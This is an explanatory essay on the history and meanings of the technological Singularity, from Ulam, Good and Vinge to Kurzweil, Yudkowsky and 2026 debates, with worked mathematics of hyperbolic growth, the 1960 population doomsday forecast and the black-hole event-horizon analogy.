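# The Singularity as a Limit of Human Prediction, and Whether It Has Already Begun

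## What people have meant by the Singularity

The Singularity, or technological Singularity, is a proposed threshold in history tied to the arrival of intelligence greater than human. Writers agree on little beyond that. In the infinite-point reading, it is a date at which some measure of progress, or its rate of growth, would become infinite. In the limit-of-prediction reading, it is a threshold past which human models can no longer predict what will happen. The second reading comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who set it out in 1983 and 1993 and had two important forerunners.

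### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to human history in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

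That sentence is the only record of the conversation. It is Ulam's summary, and he did not note when they spoke or which of them said what. Just before it, Ulam reports that von Neumann once worried that scientific curiosity might fade and people's minds turn to entirely different things. The passage does not mention thinking machines. In Ulam's view, most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but the calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards never came.

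The statistician I. J. Good brought thinking machines into this history and worked on the idea for more than a decade. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, suggested that a machine would probably go from being our intellectual inferior to being our superior once it could program itself. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that an "explosion" would follow when people used a good enough machine to design a better one. Good (1962) compared the costs of machines at different levels of intelligence. The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The equivalent of a baby would cost many times as much, and the equivalent of the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could then teach this last machine its own construction.

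The most widely cited version comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

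B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good accepted the economic point but argued that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. He thought it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century, which did not happen. He was much less willing to predict what would follow, calling the change to society "unimaginable" and declining to guess the principles on which ultraintelligent machines would design their successors.

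Two current terms come from this argument. *Superintelligence*, the modern name for what Good had in mind, means a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems repeatedly building more capable successors with little human direction. This would become an intelligence explosion if the improvement kept accelerating, but it could also occur without an explosion if each round of improvement made the next one harder to achieve.

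### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge recalled in a 2001 interview that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He published the idea in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. That piece is the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, and in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* Vinge calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

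In 1983, Vinge already described the Singularity as a limit on prediction. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", after which the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". This comparison is with the centre of the black hole and differs from the comparison with its boundary, the event horizon. Vinge thought that science-fiction writers already felt the difficulty, because a writer who set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible to the reader.

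Ten years later, Vinge stated the idea in full at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He described four ways such intelligence might arise. Researchers might build a computer that was "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network and its users might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The interface between people and computers might become so intimate that users could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

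The Singularity in Vinge's sense does not require artificial intelligence. He called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely an easier route than AI alone, because it starts from the human mind, where the hardest problems of development have already been solved.

Vinge based his dates mostly on hardware. Three of the four routes depended on faster computers, and computers had improved steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. When he annotated the essay a decade later in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2003) still thought the range reasonable.

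Vinge used evolution to argue that superhuman intelligence would make a great difference. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each experiment has to happen in the real world. Humans can run experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such simulations at far higher speed would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Such a mind could also work on creating more intelligent minds, so each step would come sooner than the last. Vinge called this a singularity because it is a point at which our models fail and "a new reality rules".

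Vinge returns to science-fiction writers in the essay, describing "an opaque wall across the future". Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their most diligent extrapolations now reached it soon. Even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to beings beyond the human, as galactic empires once had.

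Vinge distinguished his idea of the Singularity from those of von Neumann and Good. Von Neumann had used the word, but he appeared to be thinking of "normal progress" rather than superhuman intellect. For Vinge, superhumanity was the essence, and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In the 2001 interview he allowed that his idea and von Neumann's overlapped, since both men expected, for different reasons, a situation that nobody could know in advance. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This is a little hard on Good, whose 1965 paper mentions an unimaginable transformation of society in the sentence just after the passage Vinge quotes.

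Some of the essay's expectations can also be compared with events. Vinge expected that, on the way to the Singularity, automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, who had only been adjusting some parameters. He also imagined a future without the Singularity, in which hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work that further progress needed. People would own some very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up, and what looked like a golden age would be the end of progress.

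### Kurzweil's curves

The best-known popular version came twelve years after Vinge's essay and is a different idea under the same name. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He defined the period by its pace of change and treated superhuman intelligence as one of the things technological trends would produce along the way.

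Kurzweil's central premise, which he called the law of accelerating returns, was that evolution inherently speeds up, and he took technology to be a continuation of evolution. In his models, the rate at which people replace one fundamental technical approach with another was doubling every decade. If so, the entire twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Another twenty years' worth would take only fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. The twenty-first century would bring something like 20,000 years' worth. He argued that most forecasters went wrong because they assumed change would continue at its current rate, and any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight.

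A curve like this can be used to predict dates. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil predicted that growth would look "essentially vertical" before the middle of the century, although he noted that the growth rates would remain mathematically finite. The Christian Science Monitor's 2005 news report *Progress at light speed* gave his date for the Singularity as around 2045. Kurzweil also held in 2005 that the transition was already in its early stages.

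Kurzweil described in some detail the future that Vinge thought no one could predict. He expected people to live as long as they wanted. By the end of the century, he wrote, the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence, and no distinction would remain between human and machine or between physical and virtual reality. He cited von Neumann in support, but he treated Ulam's paraphrase as a quotation and read its "ever accelerating progress" as exponential growth, which is more than Ulam wrote. The same chapter has an epigraph from the writer Michael Anissimov, who expected recursive self-improvement to bring a discontinuity that he could not "even begin to predict". That is Vinge's idea, and it fits poorly with the section below it, which is about how to forecast with exponentials.

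Vinge treated the difference partly as one of speed. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition takes a very short time, from a "soft takeoff", in which it takes years, and he listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoff. He added that people might not agree on when a soft takeoff began or ended.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 the word had so many meanings that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) tried to sort them out on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work. He identified three schools of thought and distinguished each one's modest core claim from its much bolder strong claim.

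| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | People expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. But technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide. | Technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can say with fair precision when new technologies, AI included, will arrive. |
| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind and be far weirder than most science fiction. | To know what a superhuman mind would do, you must be at least as smart yourself. The future after such minds exist is therefore absolutely unpredictable. |
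| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can create greater intelligence, the loop closes and feeds itself. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

Yudkowsky named Kurzweil as an advocate of the first school and Vinge of the second, and put Good and himself in the third. The "more than one" in the last strong claim comes from nuclear physics. If each improvement set off 0.9 others on average, a first improvement would lead to about ten in all, including the first, and the process would die out. At 1.1, it would keep growing until something outside it intervened.

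Yudkowsky wrote that the three core claims support one another. He did not explain how, but the links are easy to infer. If technology is accelerating, the means of improving on human intelligence should arrive sooner than intuition suggests. If intelligence is the source of technology, improving it should speed technology up again, which is another reason to distrust the recent past as a guide to the future. And the more this loop produces minds unlike human ones, the stranger their world should be.

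The strong claims, by contrast, contradict each other. Suppose someone extends today's curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, no such prediction is possible, because it would require outguessing a superhuman mind. If the strong explosion claim is true, the prediction is possible but wrong, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors and no longer follow the old curve. Yudkowsky made both points. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other. The claim that smarter minds will keep improving themselves until they reach superintelligence is a forecast of what those minds will do, and the strong event-horizon claim rules out such forecasts.

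He complained that people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste". He thought a fourth meaning, which he called apocalyptism, was even worse. It treats the Singularity as a geek religion, some huge unspecified event that nerds believe in. The joke was already old by then, as the SF Encyclopedia quotes a character in a 1998 novel by Ken MacLeod who calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds".

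Yudkowsky considered the event-horizon thesis the original meaning of the word, which he credited Vinge with coining. It is less clear whether Vinge held the strong form of that thesis. In a remark that Elon University reproduces from the journalist Kevin Kelly, Vinge said he chose the name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". But in *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of the 1993 essay, Vinge (1993) offered what he called best guesses about the world beyond that point. He expected minds to communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

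## Why a point of infinite progress is a poor definition

Defining the singularity as a point of infinite progress uses the word in its mathematical sense. As a positive x approaches zero, 1/x grows past any number, but it has no value at zero. Saying that it "is infinite" there is shorthand for this growth.

A growth process can become infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity or blow-up. Some writers on AI still define the Singularity this way. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) defines it as a finite-time blow-up in an AI system's capability, and distinguishes this from growth that would take infinite time to become infinite. Which kind of growth a process has depends on how its growth rate changes with its size.

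### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth, a quantity grows at a constant percentage rate. If N is the quantity and r the rate, then dN/dt = rN, and the solution is N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting value. At 1% a year, N doubles about every 69 years. After a thousand years it is about 22,000 times its original size, which is still finite, and it remains finite at every later date.

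In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with size. The simplest case is dN/dt = kN², where the percentage rate is kN, so that a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. To solve it, divide both sides by N² and integrate from the start:

1/N₀ − 1/N = kt

Writing T for 1/(kN₀) and rearranging gives

N = 1/(k(T − t))

The denominator reaches zero at t = T. With N = 1 at the start and k = 0.01 a year, T is 100 years. The table compares this curve with an exponential that starts with the same value and the same 1% growth rate.

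| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1% a year |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 | 2% a year |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 | 10% a year |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 | 100% a year |
| 100 | 2.72 | no value | no value |
| 101 | 2.75 | −100 | meaningless |

The hyperbolic quantity always doubles in half the time that remains. The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12½, and so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. For year 101, in the last row, the formula gives minus 100. No population or stock of knowledge can be negative, so the formula can't be used to predict what happens after T.

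Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that a blow-up follows if the percentage rate rises with any positive power of N, however small, so the argument doesn't require squaring. In some equations N itself stays finite and only its rate of growth becomes infinite.

Exponential and hyperbolic growth look much alike for a long time, although only hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. At year 20, the exponential in the table has reached 1.22 and the hyperbola 1.25, so anyone working from rough data could easily mistake one for the other.

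### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

World population is the best test of such a date, because estimates go back two thousand years and the predicted date has now passed. In *Science* in November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to population estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

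Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Animals compete for food and space, the growth rate falls as numbers rise, and the population levels off in an S-shaped curve, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people might be different. Because they communicate, they can form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature. More people might then mean better technology and faster growth. They took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best-fitting curve of this type:

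N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola worked out above, and it stayed within about 7% of the estimates on average. The .87 in the date gives 13 November. The paper put the uncertainty at five and a half years either way, so naming a day was showmanship, and IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that some commentators took the whole paper as tongue in cheek. But the fit was serious enough, and the paper calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

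The next table compares the formula's predictions with the actual figures. The actual figures up to 2000 are based on milestones that Johansen and Sornette list, and the 2024 figure is the United Nations one given in HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
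| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

For three decades the real population stayed above the doomsday curve. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead at the halfway point, which he put in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says it fell behind from about 1993. The accounts are only a year apart and the curves cross at a shallow angle, so neither date is clearly better.

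But the process behind the curve had changed much earlier. Johansen and Sornette put the peak in the growth rate at 2.1% a year in 1970, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom UA.News also cites, puts it in the early 1960s. The formula required growth to reach about 2.7% a year by 1990. Growth was falling instead, and the total stayed above the curve only because it was already ahead. So the formula stayed accurate for some twenty years after its central assumption had stopped being true.

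That assumption was that population growth would keep speeding up as the population grew. The economist Michael Kremer later proposed a mechanism for this, which Johansen and Sornette describe. It assumes that a larger population has more ideas, that better technology produces more food, and that all the extra food goes to supporting more people rather than raising living standards. Population then grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. Kremer found that this roughly matched population estimates going back a million years.

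Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that the population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food supply kept more children alive, not because parents chose to have more. As child deaths fell in the twentieth century, parents had smaller families, helped by contraception and the move to cities. The 1960 paper had calculated that holding the population steady would mean cutting the birth rate to about half. According to IBTimes UK, the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

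The date was also less firm than its stated error suggested. *End of the world in 2026?*, an account of the model on the Lithuanian science site Mokslas plius, shows that a doomsday near 2100 fits the data reasonably well if the exponent rises to 1.17. The formula also breaks down when run backwards. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, but astronomers in 1960 thought the universe was about 24 billion years old. Von Foerster and his colleagues reported this cheerfully and said such inconsistencies were to be expected, since the assumption of a communicating species loses its meaning in the remote past. A similar caution applies to extending the formula into the future.

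Exponential growth could not have produced the forecast's date, because it never becomes infinite in a finite time, although several news reports marking the anniversary, including one by UA.News, described the forecast as exponential.

### What Johansen and Sornette made of the infinity

Four decades after the doomsday paper, Johansen and Sornette repeated its analysis with world population, world economic output and several stock-market indices. All had grown faster than exponentially for most of their recorded history and seemed to point to a singularity in the middle of the twenty-first century.

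The date of the singularity was hard to estimate. A simple curve fitted to population gave 2078. Adding oscillations that quicken as the singularity approaches gave 2056 for the best fit and 2079 for the second best. After the curve was refitted with a few points missing from either end of the data, the final estimate was 2052, give or take ten years. The one version of the data that ended in 1970 gave a clearly different result.

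They called an infinite population "clearly impossible on a finite Earth". They saw a singularity as an idealisation that never occurs in nature but signals a coming change of regime. One of their examples is a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the ideal equations, it goes through infinitely many rotations in a finite time. A real coin speeds up until air drag and contact with the table take over, and then it stops abruptly. On this view, the slowdown in population growth after 1970 was the first sign that the new regime had begun, rather than a refutation of the singularity. The change came about 80 years early, which is only 4% of the two thousand years of data.

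This seems right as an account of what infinities in models mean, and physicists treat them the same way in many other fields. But it is close to unfalsifiable as a forecast, because continued acceleration until 2050 would have confirmed the theory, and the slowdown around 1970 confirms it too. The eighty years between those dates are also a long time for anyone who wants to plan for the event.

The equations also did not show what the new regime would be. Johansen and Sornette end their paper with scenarios that they introduce as attempts to guess, including a severe recession on an exhausted planet, a balanced economy built on knowledge, and the settlement of other planets followed by another acceleration.

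### Why the steep part always seems to lie just ahead

Most of the curves in popular books about the Singularity are exponentials, which can look as though they reach infinity at some date but never do. If something doubles every year, then in any year it is about a thousand times larger than it was ten years earlier and about a thousand times smaller than it will be ten years later. Moving along an exponential has the same effect as changing the scale of the vertical axis, so no point on the curve is special.

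The journalist Kevin Kelly's 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, in The Technium, argues that how steep an exponential curve looks depends on where the chart ends. On a chart that ends thirty years from now, the curve looks flat for most of its length and then shoots upwards at the right-hand edge. If we extend the chart by ten years and redraw it to fit the page, the part that was nearly vertical looks almost flat, and the steep part is at the new edge. Kelly concluded that a singularity defined by the steepness of the curve has always been near and always will be. The "knee of the curve", which Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Near* thought technology was just beginning to reach, also moves when we redraw the chart.

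The neuroscientist Anil Seth said in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (August 2026) that from anywhere on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind. Feeling that we are at a critical point is therefore poor evidence that we have reached one. Seth thought people would be able to identify the Singularity only in hindsight.

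Kurzweil (2006) replied to Kelly within months in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He granted that an exponential looks the same everywhere but argued that absolute levels matter. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled three times from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million machines to 80 million, and the consequences were far greater.

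This is a good reply, but it changes the definition. The second set of doublings was important because of how many people the network had come to reach, which nobody could have read off the curve. A threshold of this kind has to come from some fact about the world, such as the arrival of machines more capable than people, and the steepness of the curve is then no part of its definition.

Neither Kelly's argument nor Seth's applies to a true hyperbola, where the doubling time keeps shrinking. An observer who knew that the growth was hyperbolic could calculate the time left before the infinite point by multiplying the doubling time by two. Evidence for such a point would therefore have to show the doubling time continuing to shrink, and a single burst of faster growth would not be enough.

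### Whether intelligence could keep accelerating

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence will grow like that for long. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that would have to follow.

Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most models therefore use hyperbolic growth. In one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level a few days before the eighteen-month point, and becomes infinite at eighteen months. Thorstad argues that claims this strong need unusually strong evidence, and he offers four further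 reasons to doubt them.

The most important reason to doubt infinite progress is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a circuit about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold over that time, so they needed far more people and money to keep up the pace. Thorstad thinks machine researchers would meet the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

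Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and one-tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware depends on mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. Hardware faces physical limits too. When Thorstad wrote, the smallest transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

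His last reason is that more computing power has produced surprisingly small gains. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, in which performance improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

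That last argument depends on how one measures performance. Chess and Go players are rated in Elo points, and a given gap in points corresponds to a given ratio in the odds of winning, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. The same progress can therefore count as linear or exponential, and nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence. This is a problem for Thorstad's evidence, but a worse one for defining the singularity as a point of infinite progress. Progress can become infinite in one unit and stay finite in another. A score out of 100, for example, can never become infinite, however capable the machine. A claim that progress will become infinite on some date means little until someone specifies the unit and explains why it matters.

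*Rebooting the Singularity*, a draft paper by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, makes the best reply to Thorstad. Its empirical half is that the historical cases lacked a feedback loop that AI could create. In those cases people did the research, and their discoveries did not automatically increase the number of researchers. If AI systems do the research, better AI means more or better researchers, which could more than make up for the growing difficulty of the problems.

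In 2001, Johansen and Sornette worked out the mathematics of a similar case. Suppose the growth of knowledge depends on existing knowledge raised to the power θ and on capital raised to the power β. If capital stays fixed, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time only if θ is greater than 1. When θ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, in the sense that the percentage growth of knowledge falls as knowledge accumulates. But if better technology also produces more capital, which goes back into research, the condition becomes θ + β > 1. This condition is met if both are 0.6, even though neither is large enough alone. Computers that run AI researchers are a kind of capital, so diminishing returns to research do not by themselves rule out acceleration, which depends on whether the feedback is strong enough.

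Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's model has a similar threshold. It depends on r, which is roughly the number of times the efficiency of algorithms doubles when research effort doubles once. If the supply of AI researchers rises in proportion to that efficiency, growth accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. One estimate of r in the draft, for algorithms that solve a standard class of optimisation problem, has a corrected 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42, which allows either outcome.

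The same reader objected that doubling the copies of one AI system is not equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, because each human brings different training and ideas, while the copies would share blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment in which a laboratory can duplicate its best engineer, Ava. The copies would begin alike but could retrain and find new ideas, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring humans soon has to take weaker candidates. The reader conceded the point for a few copies but not for a company made up only of Avas. Nobody has yet run the experiment at that scale, and the conclusion depends heavily on the result.

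The feedback argument supports a period of acceleration, but bottlenecks and physical limits would eventually end it, so progress would not become infinite. *Rebooting the Singularity* separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version has better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying for safety. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly states that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improving AI could still change within a short time in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may not be much of an obstacle to a short advance beyond present knowledge. An advance of that size might put machines well ahead of people without progress ever becoming infinite.

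Kurzweil, whose charts did more than anyone's to spread the picture of a vertical line, does not defend the idea of infinite progress either. In his reply to Kelly, he wrote that the metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside, and had never meant a point of infinity, which puts him much closer to Vinge.

A formula that reaches infinity at some date must have stopped being usable by then. The population curve failed some thirty years before its date, but demographers who tracked births and deaths could still make sensible forecasts after 2000. An infinity in a formula therefore cannot support the broader claim made by the limit-of-prediction reading, that no human model will work past the threshold.

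## What an event horizon is and how far the comparison holds

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing inside can get out, not even light. The event horizon is the boundary of that region. It has no substance, and a traveller who reached it would find no wall or membrane there. For a black hole that does not rotate, the radius R of the horizon depends only on the mass M:

R = 2GM/c²

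Here G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. The formula gives about 3 km for every solar mass.

The singularity lies inside the horizon, at the centre in the simplest picture. There general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite density, and most physicists take this to mean that the theory no longer applies, as with the infinity in the population formula. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon, although many physicists called it a singularity until about 1960. The original equations for a black hole give an infinity there as well as at the centre, but the one at the horizon comes from the choice of coordinates, much as longitude is undefined at the North Pole even though the ice there is ordinary.

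Popular accounts of the technological Singularity often confuse the event horizon, which lets no signals out, with the singularity, where the theory breaks down. The writer Stewart Brand used the horizon comparison as early as 1993, when he introduced Vinge's essay in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* and wondered whether people were approaching a metaphorical event horizon "beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable". In *The Singularity*, Brand (1999) defined the horizon and the singularity separately and quoted Stephen Hawking's statement that our ability to predict the future would break down at the singularity. A few paragraphs later, though, he moved the failure of prediction from the centre of the black hole to its edge, describing the future "beyond the imagined event horizon" as the part that people treat as unknowable.

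### Outsiders cannot see in

A distant observer never sees a traveller cross the horizon. Light from the traveller takes longer and longer to reach the observer, so the image slows down, reddens and fades. Nothing the traveller sends after crossing ever arrives, but the traveller can still receive light from outside.

Information also travels only one way through history, but this is true at every moment, not just at a particular boundary. People in 2050 will be able to read records from 2026 but won't be able to send messages back. We receive no signals from tomorrow morning either, yet we know a good deal about it because we can predict it with models.

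An event horizon limits observation, but models also work for the inside of a black hole, and prediction fails only near the centre. No physicist has received a signal from beyond a horizon, yet physicists can use general relativity to calculate that someone who fell freely from far away into a black hole of 4 million solar masses would reach the singularity about 26 seconds after crossing the horizon.

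This is awkward for the usual comparison, because Vinge claims that models fail. His opaque wall across the future hides what lies beyond it, as an event horizon does, and his idea depends on that. But he also needs an argument that people could not work out what is behind the wall, and the comparison with a horizon doesn't provide one. His 1983 comparison with the centre of a black hole was closer to what he meant than the event horizon that Kurzweil later offered in its place.

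The blocked view fits best when somebody stays outside, as the characters do in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the novel through which Brand first met the idea. In Brand's summary, they sit out of time in devices called bobbles and emerge to find the rest of humanity gone. They work out that innovations which once took years had begun to take months and then days, and then the record stops. The comparison is still imperfect, because a distant observer of an event horizon would see the last events before the crossing slow down, whereas the characters find that events sped up.

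Brand's 1999 essay divides living people the same way. Some ride each new technology "over the event horizon into invisibility", while others lag behind and still feel its pull but can no longer see it. Such a split could happen if superhuman intelligence came to a small group first, which some of Vinge's routes allow. In most current discussion of the Singularity, however, all of humanity crosses together, so nobody is left outside to lose sight of those who crossed.

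### Nothing that crosses can return

Inside the horizon, every possible path leads towards the singularity. Whatever engine the traveller has, getting out would require moving faster than light. The singularity lies in the traveller's future, as tomorrow lies in ours, so the traveller can't avoid it by changing direction.

Applied literally to history, this is also trivial, because nobody can return to 1900. The more interesting version is that people can no longer stop or undo the process. That is the natural reading of "we are past the event horizon", the claim that opens "The Gentle Singularity", a June 2025 essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

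Being unable to stop something is different from being unable to foresee it. Astronomers might predict a comet's impact to the minute but have no way to prevent it, while a chemist who has no idea what a reaction will produce may still be able to turn off the burner. The Live Science report on the claims of 2026 shifts from prediction to control. It first describes the Singularity as a threshold beyond which humans cannot predict the technology's advance, and later describes Altman and Elon Musk as suggesting that we have crossed "the point of no return".

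Vinge held a version of both ideas. He thought the Singularity would happen if it could, because each advance in automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. But he also compared the event to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and thought people were free to choose the starting conditions. In his account, a return is impossible because of competition, which depends on what people do.

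Some of the people building these systems evidently think progress could still be slowed. According to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a statement in July 2026 to ask governments to prepare ways of slowing the development of the most advanced AI. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories would have had little reason to ask governments to prepare if they thought a collective stop was already impossible. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that people can still shut the systems off and, mainly out of greed, do not.

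Marcus may underestimate how hard it would be to get rival companies and governments to act together. But competition only makes turning back more or less difficult, and an agreement can still reverse course, whereas passengers inside a black hole could not escape even if they all agreed to.

### A traveller may notice nothing

The larger a black hole is, the less it stretches a traveller at the horizon. The stretching occurs because gravity pulls harder on the feet of someone falling feet first than on the head. For a body of length L at distance R from the centre of a black hole of mass M, the difference in acceleration is 2GML/R³. At the horizon, R is proportional to M, so the difference is proportional to M/M³, or 1/M².

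The table gives the figures for a body 2 metres long. Here g is the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface, and the larger mass is roughly that of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

| Mass | Radius of horizon | Stretching at horizon | Time from horizon to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Suns | 30 km | 21 million g | 0.07 milliseconds |
| 4 million Suns | 12 million km | 0.00013 g | 26 seconds |

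The masses differ by a factor of 400,000, and the stretching differs by the square of that, 160 billion. At the smaller black hole, the stretching reaches 10 g while the traveller is still about 3,800 km away, so nobody would reach the horizon alive. At the larger one, the traveller would feel nothing unusual and would never lose sight of their own feet. A blog post, *The event horizon is near*, says the gravitational gradient rips apart anyone who gets near an event horizon, which is true only of small black holes.

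In late July 2026, after Altman had said on a podcast that we were now in the Singularity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared entering it to crossing an event horizon unnoticed. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes his remarks to Business Insider, in which he said it might be impossible to know exactly when the crossing happens. He said that someone falling into a black hole will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off forever from the rest of the universe, yet to them "everything still seems the same as before".

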